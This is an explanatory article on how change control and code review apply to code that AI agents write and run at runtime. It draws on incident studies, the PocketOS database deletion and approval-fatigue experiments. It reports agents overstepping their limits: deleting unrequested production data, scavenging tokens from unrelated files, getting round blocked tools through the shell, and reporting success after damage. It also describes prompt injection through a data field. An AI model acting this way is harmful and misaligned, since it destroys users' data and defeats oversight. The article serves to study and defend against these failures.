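# Change management and code review for code that an AI agent writes and runs at runtime

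## How software changes are controlled, and how an agent's runtime code differs

Change management is an organisation's procedure for proposing, assessing, approving, making and recording changes to its computer systems. It includes code review, in which someone other than the author reads new code, usually before it is added to the existing code. Both practices developed for people who write programs over hours or days and release them later. An AI agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results, can write a script and run it on live data seconds later, and the script may never be run again. Several other checks can replace review here, and they differ a good deal in how they work and what they miss.

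The US government's catalogue of security controls has an entry for change control. According to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation first decides which types of change it will control. It then reviews each proposal, approves or disapproves it with security and privacy in mind, documents the decision, carries out the approved change, keeps the record for a set time and monitors the activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* describes a scope well beyond program code, including configuration settings, operating procedures and unscheduled changes.

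### One ordinary change, from proposal to rollback

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants the site to lock a customer's account after ten wrong passwords. The engineer first writes a short proposal, so that colleagues can see the reason for the change and object before anyone has done much work on it. The engineer then writes the code in a private copy of the codebase, the company's shared source code, and a version control system records which lines changed and who changed them. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the US standards agency's framework for secure software development, suggests tracing every change to an individual account and having the owner of a piece of code approve other people's changes to it.

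The next step is code review. In the process Google describes, the author uploads a snapshot of the change with a description, and the review tool shows a diff, a line-by-line comparison with the existing code. Reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google wants three approvals: one from an engineer who has checked that the code is correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone qualified to judge style in that programming language. Often a single colleague gives all three. For the lockout feature, a reviewer might ask whether the count of wrong passwords goes back to zero after a correct one. Review is partly meant to catch bugs, but Google puts more weight on whether other engineers will understand the code later. The review also stays on file for anyone who wonders why the code looks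 as it does.

Automated tests run the new code and compare what it does with what it should do. One test here would enter ten wrong passwords and then the right one, and check that the site still blocks the login. A vulnerability scan looks for security weaknesses, mostly by static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. NIST's minimum list for developer testing also contains a search for hard-coded secrets, such as a database password left in the source, and a check of included software components. A person then goes through what the tools report.

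Someone also has to approve the change before it goes live. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes the traditional arrangement, in which a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team approves each change. It recommends peer review instead. Both approaches aim for segregation of duties, meaning that no single person should be able to both write a change and put it into production, the live system that customers use.

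Even then the shop would not give the new version to everybody at once, because test environments never match production exactly and tests don't cover every situation, so some defects get through. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The part of the service with the new version is the canary, and the rest is the control. If the new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of the 20% it would be without a canary. A staged rollout is the general practice of applying a change to a small share of its targets and widening it only if nothing goes wrong.

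That decision is based on monitoring. If the canary's error rate drifts too far from the control's, the deployment system pauses and rolls back, restoring the previous version. NIST suggests that software should return automatically to its last known good configuration when an update fails. Rollback doesn't necessarily undo what the faulty version did while it was running. For example, if it locked out two hundred customers, they stay locked out until someone restores their access.

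### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests and can also block or record them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action such as editing a file, running a command or contacting a remote service. The harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

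Each tool call is a short piece of structured text. Codex's shell tool (a shell is the program that runs typed commands on a computer) accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit, and only the command is required. In Bolin's example, the model calls the tool with `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. A command that empties a database would go in the same field. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists "Any command you could run" among the things the company's coding agent can reach, so an agent with a shell has roughly the powers of the person who started it.

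People use these words loosely, and Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same program. Distinguishing them is useful because the model can only output a request, and something outside the model determines whether that request has any effect. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. Every gate has to be in the harness or beyond it, for instance in the database that receives the command.

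The harness can also run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. A bad command there can damage only what the sandbox exposes. But a sandbox may cover less than its users suppose. The one in Codex applies only to the built-in shell tool, so other tools, such as those from MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to outside services), have to provide their own safeguards. A sandbox also can't fully isolate an agent whose task is to change a production database, because the agent needs to reach that database. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that it can't do the same for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

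### Three kinds of code

The ordinary release process still works for much of the code an agent writes. If an agent had written the lockout feature and submitted it for merging into the shared codebase, the engineer's colleagues would have received a diff, and the tests, scanner and canary could have checked the change as before. Reviewers may have much more code to read than they used to, but they still read it before it is merged.

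Runtime code is code or commands that an agent writes during a task and runs at once, outside the release process. In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of agents built around code, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "agent-initiated code artifacts" from the model's own abilities and the ready-made harness. These artifacts include temporary tools, tests and small workflows that the agent creates, runs, observes and revises within its loop. Fu, Wei and colleagues consider them relatively underexplored.

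An agent often produces both code for merging and runtime code in the same session. Anthropic lists six steps that Claude Code might take when a user asks it to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The edit can go to a reviewer, but the commands that ran the tests have already taken effect by the time the reviewer opens it. Those effects are usually minor. However, if the test suite starts by emptying a database table and the session is connected to the production database, the tests will have emptied the production table before the review begins.

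An agent also has its own configuration, which includes its standing instructions, tools, choice of model and permissions. Claude Code reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and a settings file can list commands that it may run without asking. These files persist, and people can review them like any others. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends such review in *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, with every change to an agent going through a documented process. The organisation sorts changes by technical scope (prompt, tool, model or architecture) and by business impact. A small rewording of a prompt with no business impact passes quickly, while a new tool that affects legal compliance gets the full review. Configuration sets the conditions under which runtime code runs, so one new line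 in the list of permitted commands can allow thousands of later commands to run without anyone looking at them.

Runtime code is the hard case, since it has usually run before anyone could have opened a diff.

### An invented example: the account cleanup

The following case is invented, including its numbers. A company keeps its customer accounts in a production table of 40,000 rows, one for each account. An employee asks an agent to delete the accounts that nobody has used for three years. The agent inspects the table, finds a field for the date of last login, and writes a script, `cleanup.py`, around this selection:

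```python
old = [a for a in accounts
       if (a.last_login or date.min) < cutoff]
```

In some accounts the last-login field is empty. Python stops with an error when a program compares an empty value with a date, so the model's selection code substitutes `date.min`, the earliest date Python can represent, for any empty value. This avoids the error, but it also makes those accounts appear to have last been used about two thousand years ago.

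| Accounts | Number |
| --- | --- |
| In the production table | 40,000 |
| Unused for three years, so due for deletion | 1,200 |
| Last-login field empty, not due for deletion | 300 |
| Selected by the script | 1,500 |

An empty field means only that nobody recorded a login, so some of those 300 customers may have signed in yesterday. One deletion in five would be wrong, but the script would finish normally and the agent would report 1,500 old accounts deleted.

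The agent creates the script with one tool call, a file edit, and asks to run it with another. The command in the second call is just `python cleanup.py`. A check that examines only that command will miss the faulty selection, which is in the file, and the 300 customers, who are in the database.

### Four answers, and the terms for judging them

The most direct answer is approval per action, in which a person, or a second model acting as a model approver, looks at each tool call and allows or blocks it. A policy engine is a program that allows or denies each action by explicit rules, for example a rule that no agent may delete more than 100 production rows in an hour. A dry run is a trial that shows what an action would do before anyone makes its effects permanent, which for the cleanup would mean a list of 1,500 accounts. A capability-scoped tool API replaces the open shell with a fixed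 set of functions as the only way for the agent's code to affect the world, each limited to what the task needs, such as a function that deletes one account and refuses if the account has no login date. (A capability is a permission for one kind of effect on a stated set of targets. The harness or the program holds it, and the model does not.)

An organisation can combine these and need not apply all of them to every action. Fu and colleagues describe hooks, small checks that the harness runs just before a tool call to validate its arguments or block it. They also describe three tiers of permission: reading only, editing inside a sandbox, and full access, which covers credentials, deployment commands and destructive file operations. They would require a person's approval for the full-access tier, which would surely include a script that logs in to a production database and deletes customer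 records.

Two rates describe how well any gate sorts actions. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Suppose a gate checks 1,010 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It lets 2 of the harmful ones through and stops 50 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2/10, or 20%, and its false-block rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. Only 8 of the 58 actions it stopped were harmful. Because harmful actions are rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most of the alarms are false. Lowering one rate also tends to raise the other. Google describes this trade-off for canaries, where a strict definition of acceptable behaviour rejects good releases and a loose one lets bad releases pass, and adds that operators may ignore or disable a noisy check.

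Neither rate measures how much damage a missed action does. The usual term for everything an action could damage if it went wrong is blast radius. Limiting it is one purpose of a careful rollout, and AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists canary releases among the ways to limit the "scope of impact" of a defect. The blast radius of `python cleanup.py` is everything the script's database login has permission to change. That is at least all 40,000 accounts, and perhaps other tables, although this particular mistake would destroy only 300 accounts.

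The cleanup goes wrong through an honest mistake, but someone can also make an agent go wrong on purpose. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. The loop makes this possible because the harness appends the output of each tool call to the same prompt that holds the user's request. If the accounts table had a free-text notes field, a customer could enter a sentence telling any AI system that reads the record to export the whole table to an outside address. The agent would read that sentence while inspecting the data, before writing any of the script.

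## Which assumptions of code review fail for runtime code

Code review depends on conditions that ordinary software development usually meets, so engineers seldom spell them out:

1. The code exists before it runs.
2. The code that someone reviewed is the code that runs.
3. A reader can predict what the code will do from its text and from a known environment.
4. There is time to review it.
5. There is little enough of it for people to read.
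6. If a bad change gets through, someone can revert it.

Some of these conditions failed long before agents existed, whenever an administrator typed a command straight into a live system. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk from Google, attributes many outages to this kind of direct access, including typos and tests accidentally run against production. It proposes that every production change go through automation, a safe proxy (a program that stands between the person and the system) or an audited "break-glass" procedure (an emergency override that leaves a record). The problem is worse for runtime code, because an agent can issue hundreds of commands in a session and its user may not look at any of them.

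### Whether the reviewed code is the code that runs

A reviewer can't read the whole program in advance, because the agent writes each step after reading the result of the one before. The account cleanup starts with only the employee's request. The agent then writes a query to inspect the table, then the script, and perhaps a second version of the script if the first one crashes. The harness can hold each tool call until someone has read it, but that person has to judge the code without knowing what the agent will do afterwards.

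The ordinary process can also ensure that nobody alters the code between approval and execution. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company did this in 2024 on Borg, the system that runs its services. The build system gives each program a signed certificate that records which source code it was built from and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Borg starts a program only if it meets the policy for that service, and by default the policy requires code from the shared codebase. Arguments and settings go through review too, so an engineer can't start an approved program with a different argument.

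An agent's shell has no such link between approval and execution unless the harness adds one. If a reviewer reads `cleanup.py` and approves `python cleanup.py`, but the agent then edits the file, the same command runs different code. Some harnesses also offer to remember an approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt in which Codex asks to run a short script that replaces one word in one file. One option is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` edits files in place, choosing that option would also approve later edits to other files.

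The data may change between review and execution even if the code does not. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies a term from computer security, time-of-check to time-of-use, to agents. An agent reads or validates something in one step and acts on it in the next, but somebody else changes it in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports such flaws in 12% of the agents' runs before countermeasures and 8% after. In the cleanup, someone might approve a list of 1,500 accounts an hour before the script runs, and a customer on the list might log in during that hour. If the script works from the approved list, it deletes an active customer's account. If it selects accounts again, it may delete some that nobody approved.

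Google allows some code to run without prior review. In an emergency, an engineer can run unreviewed code after giving a reason, and the system logs the job, keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the security team. Google also says that iterative machine learning work and high-frequency data analysis are poorly suited to human review before deployment, and it uses other controls for them. Much of what an agent does at runtime looks like that kind of data analysis.

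### What the text of a command shows

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a command that a reviewer could read correctly and still not know whether to allow. A user asks an agent to remove the build files, which the computer can regenerate at any time, and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which programmers use often. `make` runs named tasks from a file called the Makefile, so the first half of the line runs whatever commands the project has listed under `clean`, and the second half rebuilds the program.

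Wu and colleagues imagine two workspaces that differ only in that file. In outline, the two versions would look like this:

```make
# Workspace A
clean:
	rm -rf src/ .git/

# Workspace B
clean:
	rm -rf build/
```

In workspace B the command deletes build files, as the user wanted. In workspace A it deletes the source code and the `.git` folder, which holds the repository's history, so the usual way of recovering the source code is lost too. The second half of the line would then probably fail because there would be nothing left to compile. An approver who sees only the command sees the same text in both cases, so even a careful and intelligent one couldn't tell them apart.

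In this case the reviewer could see what the command does by opening the Makefile, but a Makefile can call a script, which can call another script or a compiled program that is hard to read. Zhong and colleagues describe a build command that triggers a malicious script inside a dependency (outside software that the project uses). The script reads the user's private login key, while the approval prompt shows only an ordinary build. A reviewer also needs to see the user's request, because the user may have asked for the source folder to be deleted.

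Ordinary code review has this weakness too, but other parts of the release process make up for it. Someone has normally reviewed the Makefile when it entered the codebase. Automated tests usually run on a machine that holds a disposable copy of the project, so a bad `clean` task wastes only a few minutes. The agent runs the same line in the user's workspace, which may contain the only copy of a day's work. Wu and colleagues therefore propose CAPER, which first runs the command in a sandbox and bases the decision on the command's effects there.

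File edits are easier to judge because the call that makes the edit contains the new text. A careful reader of `cleanup.py` could notice the substituted date. But that line would be harmless if every account had a login date, and the reader can't tell from the script that 300 accounts lack one.

### Time and volume

Earlier research on Google, Microsoft and open-source projects found that code reviews took roughly 24 hours, according to *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022). That is about 1,900 times as long as the median turn in Claude Code, which lasts about 45 seconds from when the agent starts working until it stops, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The 99.9th percentile of turn length is much higher, and rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

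Users give tasks to an agent to get them done sooner. Although a harness can hold a tool call for days, an agent that waits a day at every step is slower than doing the work by hand. Mistakes are also hard to catch by watching the agent run. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At more than 400 files a second, a user who took five seconds to reach the stop button would have lost another 2,000.

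The volume of changes is a separate problem, and slowing the agent down doesn't solve it. Review can handle very many changes if an organisation divides them among enough people. *Modern Code Review*, for example, draws on logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google. But an agent's commands all go to one person, often the person using the agent to save time. Anthropic found signs of some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. It suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring the harder tasks.

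### Whether anyone can undo the change

Rolling back code doesn't restore data, so reverting `cleanup.py` would not bring back the 300 deleted customer accounts. The company could restore them from a backup, but restoring the whole table would also discard every order and address change made since the backup. To avoid that, someone would have to identify the 300 rows and restore them by hand.

Some harm can't be reversed. An organisation can replace a leaked password, but it can't make customer records secret again once someone has used the password to read them. Other harm could have been reversed, but nobody had prepared a way to do it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work, and the show could not air.

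### 290 public reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked and refined the agent's labels.

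The study sorted the reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that lacked the relevant detail. Harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, affecting system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords (13%). Version control that covers only the project folder would not help with any of these.

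In the cases where recovery was known, 23% of users lost all the affected data and 17% lost part of it. Another 29% recovered everything with substantial effort, and 31% did so easily. In 68% of the cases where the researchers could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as though nothing had gone wrong. An agent's final report of success is therefore weak evidence that the files are intact.

All 290 reports went into the analysis of causes, and one report can have several.

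| Contributor | Reports | Most common failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 168 (58%) | An action that did not match what the user wanted (130) |
| Harness | 218 (75%) | A safeguard that did not work as intended (147) |
| User | 105 (36%) | Automatic approval of every action (80) |

The model's errors were often crude. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to remove a file named `~` and removed the user's home folder, because the shell reads that character as shorthand for the folder. The most common fault in the harness was a rule that restricted its own file tools but not the shell. If the harness blocked the read tool from opening a file, the agent could still print the file with `cat`. Users contributed by approving everything in advance, or by approving prompts that contained too little information. One such prompt was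 for `python3 setup.py`, which, like `python cleanup.py`, doesn't show what the script will do.

The harness's share of the blame may be lower than 75% among incidents that caused actual damage. The total also includes the 83 weaknesses, and someone who reports a weakness is probably complaining about a safeguard.

The larger limitation is that nobody knows how many agent sessions the 290 reports came from, so they could represent one session in a thousand or one in ten million. People are more likely to post about a lost home folder than about a file they restored in a minute, which would push up the figure for unrecoverable harm. They also rarely report harm they haven't noticed, which may partly explain why users noticed the problem immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. Claude Code has the most reports of any harness, at 97, but this may only be because it has many users.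 The collection also ends in March 2026, and newer models may fail less often or in different ways.

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and had Claude classify them. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer. This isn't a rate of harm, since most irreversible actions are presumably fine, and the classification is limited because Claude saw each call in isolation. The result does suggest that the actions most in need of review are a small part of the total, but they are difficult to identify beforehand.

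### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote about thirty hours later. Railway, the hosting company, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). PocketOS and Railway each had reason to stress the other's faults, but their accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

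The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores an application's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Under ordinary change control, the deletion would have been a new proposal, and someone other than its author would have had to approve it.

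The agent then looked for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A secrets store that only admits the programs that need it would have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production data. The usual control is least privilege, which means giving each credential only the rights its job requires. Crane says Railway offered no way to narrow a token's rights. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

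The agent used the token to send Railway a one-line request to delete a production volume, which it identified by a string of letters and digits. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which is based partly on an interview with Crane, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Separate credentials for the two environments would have made the request fail, and a second person might have asked which environment the volume was in. That person would have had to look it up, because the command doesn't contain the word "production". The Makefile example has the same problem, but with a source folder instead of a database.

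Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, and the whole process took nine seconds. Railway's website already delayed the same action by 48 hours so that a customer could cancel it, but API requests had neither the delay nor a confirmation step.

The last missing control was an independent backup. Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion removed them too, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Either way, Railway could not tell PocketOS for more than thirty hours whether the data still existed, so a tested recovery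 procedure was also missing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

Much of Crane's post is about what Crane calls the agent's confession, a text in which the agent lists the safety rules it broke. I would put less weight on it, since a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. It is more interesting that the project's configuration contained explicit safety instructions, but only as text in the prompt, with no gate to enforce them.

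### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal and works towards it but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a codebase), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

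In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges the blast radius, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The account cleanup was an honest mistake, since the employee did ask for a deletion. The PocketOS incident seems to have involved both an overeager decision to delete something and a mistaken belief that the volume belonged to staging.

The third reason is prompt injection, as in the customer's note that tells an AI system to export the accounts table. Zhong and colleagues found it in only 21 of their 290 reports, while 130 involved actions that didn't match the user's intent. The true share could be higher, because a successful injection often leaks data without the victim noticing, so the victim doesn't report it.

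The fourth is misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote around the time of its Claude 4.6 models that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action, but the cases differ in how likely a reviewer is to catch the problem. A reviewer who knows that the login field can be empty has a fair chance of spotting the faulty line in `cleanup.py`. An agent under an attacker's control, or one with its own goal, could write the script so that a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it.

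## Approval of each action by a person

Asking the user to approve each command restores human review, but the user usually wants to get on with something else and may be asked again within a minute.

### What the person sees

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Reading a file doesn't trigger a prompt, and neither do shell commands on a built-in read-only list, such as `ls` and `grep`. Manual mode was the usual default until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second model instead of the user reviews actions.

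In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent asks for permission to run tests. The prompt shows the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", and the command `npm test`. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further questions about commands that start with `npm test`, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. A user who refuses can add a comment, and the agent then continues with that comment as the reason. The agent itself writes the description of the command's purpose, as part of its tool call.

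*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, and finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. File edits often come with a diff, which is much easier to judge. Of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 involved a prompt that gave the user too little information.

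### How one answer becomes a standing permission

When a user approves an action and chooses not to be asked again, the approval may last longer than some users expect. In the version of Claude Code that Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes, this approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently for a shell command in that project. The harness saves an allow rule for the command in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

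An allow rule matches the text of a command, with `*` standing for any text. The command `devbox run` starts programs in a development environment. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run *` also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder. A rule for `python cleanup.py` would still permit that command after the code in the file changed.

Users also write such rules by hand, and many of the rules are very broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had created an allow rule for the shell, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules such as `python:*`, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The second kind is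 hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. Permission prompts were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

For a user with the `python:*` rule, Manual mode would run the account cleanup without asking.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

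The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

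The people's miss rate was 86.4% and the check's was 11.0%. Having the same people review the commands that the check allowed would have stopped only six more, lowering the check's miss rate to 10.4%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that difference, rather than fatigue, would explain part of the decline.

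The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading when nearly every prompt is routine, but I wouldn't use 13.6% as an estimate of what a database administrator would catch in production. The testers had no customers or data at risk, while developers working on their own database have more reason to read a prompt and know the system well enough to notice a command that doesn't belong. Developers might also catch less than the testers did, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while `python cleanup.py` looks harmless, and people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Anthropic published the result in the announcement of its new default and gave no false-block rate for the testers.

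Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people with an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. Participants in both studies had only to review requests, for 20 minutes or less, and more than a third of the requests were bad. The coding testers had other work to do and saw one bad prompt among dozens, which is closer to how people use agents.

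Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. That alone could make the rate higher with manual approval.

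### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier count. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which it calls approval fatigue. That may be right, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate, because most commands deserve approval. When Anthropic ran its automated check on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the check blocked only 0.4% of them. Users refuse 3% of prompts, so they don't seem especially lenient, though the comparison is rough because not all of those calls would have triggered a prompt.

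Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands. One user reads them all and refuses the 5 harmful commands, along with 25 harmless ones because there is a better way to do the job. Another user refuses 30 prompts at random. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a miss rate of zero, while the second catches 0.15 harmful commands on average, a miss rate of 97%. Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were harmful, which was possible in the experiment because the commands were planted.

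Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. People probably read plans more closely, since there are fewer of them and they are in plain language. But users also choose the rejection option, "No, keep planning", to ask for small revisions, so many of the rejections may be unrelated to danger.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Watching is a sensible way to correct an agent that has misunderstood the task, and users most often interrupted to supply missing context or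 a correction. It is much less useful against a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did, because a person has so little time to step in.

### What developers report about their own habits

Independent studies of developers at work mostly rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a share that Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

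However, 77% of respondents in the same survey said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23% said they would never let an agent delete anything. A prompt that contains the word "delete" would therefore get more attention than the average one, but a command such as `python cleanup.py` can run a script that deletes files without containing the word.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about both code review and action approval. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from the rest. The measure is loose, because a developer who approves web requests without close review but studies every deletion counts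 among the 64%. Still, developers who review code carefully evidently don't review commands with the same care.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, production changes or access to sensitive data without close review.

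This fits older research on habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate without weighing them up, and a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to permission screens or understood them. They also cite a large study of browser warnings, which found that effectiveness depends strongly on design. Better prompts may therefore be possible, and several fixes are meant to improve prompts or reduce their number.

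### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with every request, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model, not a test on people, but the testers' figures show how it could happen. Suppose a filter passes on so few prompts that the reviewer keeps catching 17% of the harmful commands they see, as when fresh, instead of 5%. If the filter forwards a share *s* of the harmful commands and lets the others run, the reviewer stops 0.17 × *s* of all harmful commands. This is more than 5% if *s* is above 0.05/0.17, or about 29%. Even a poor filter could therefore be safer than asking every time, although at least 83% of harmful commands would still run.

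Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more attentive. Yan had another group set rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. The result is still evidence against simply reducing the number of prompts, although an 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter, and the groups weren't fully randomised because Yan recruited some later participants only for the group with rules.

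The harness can also automatically approve whatever runs inside a sandbox, instead of prompting a person. This does not work for a task like the account cleanup, which has to reach production data.

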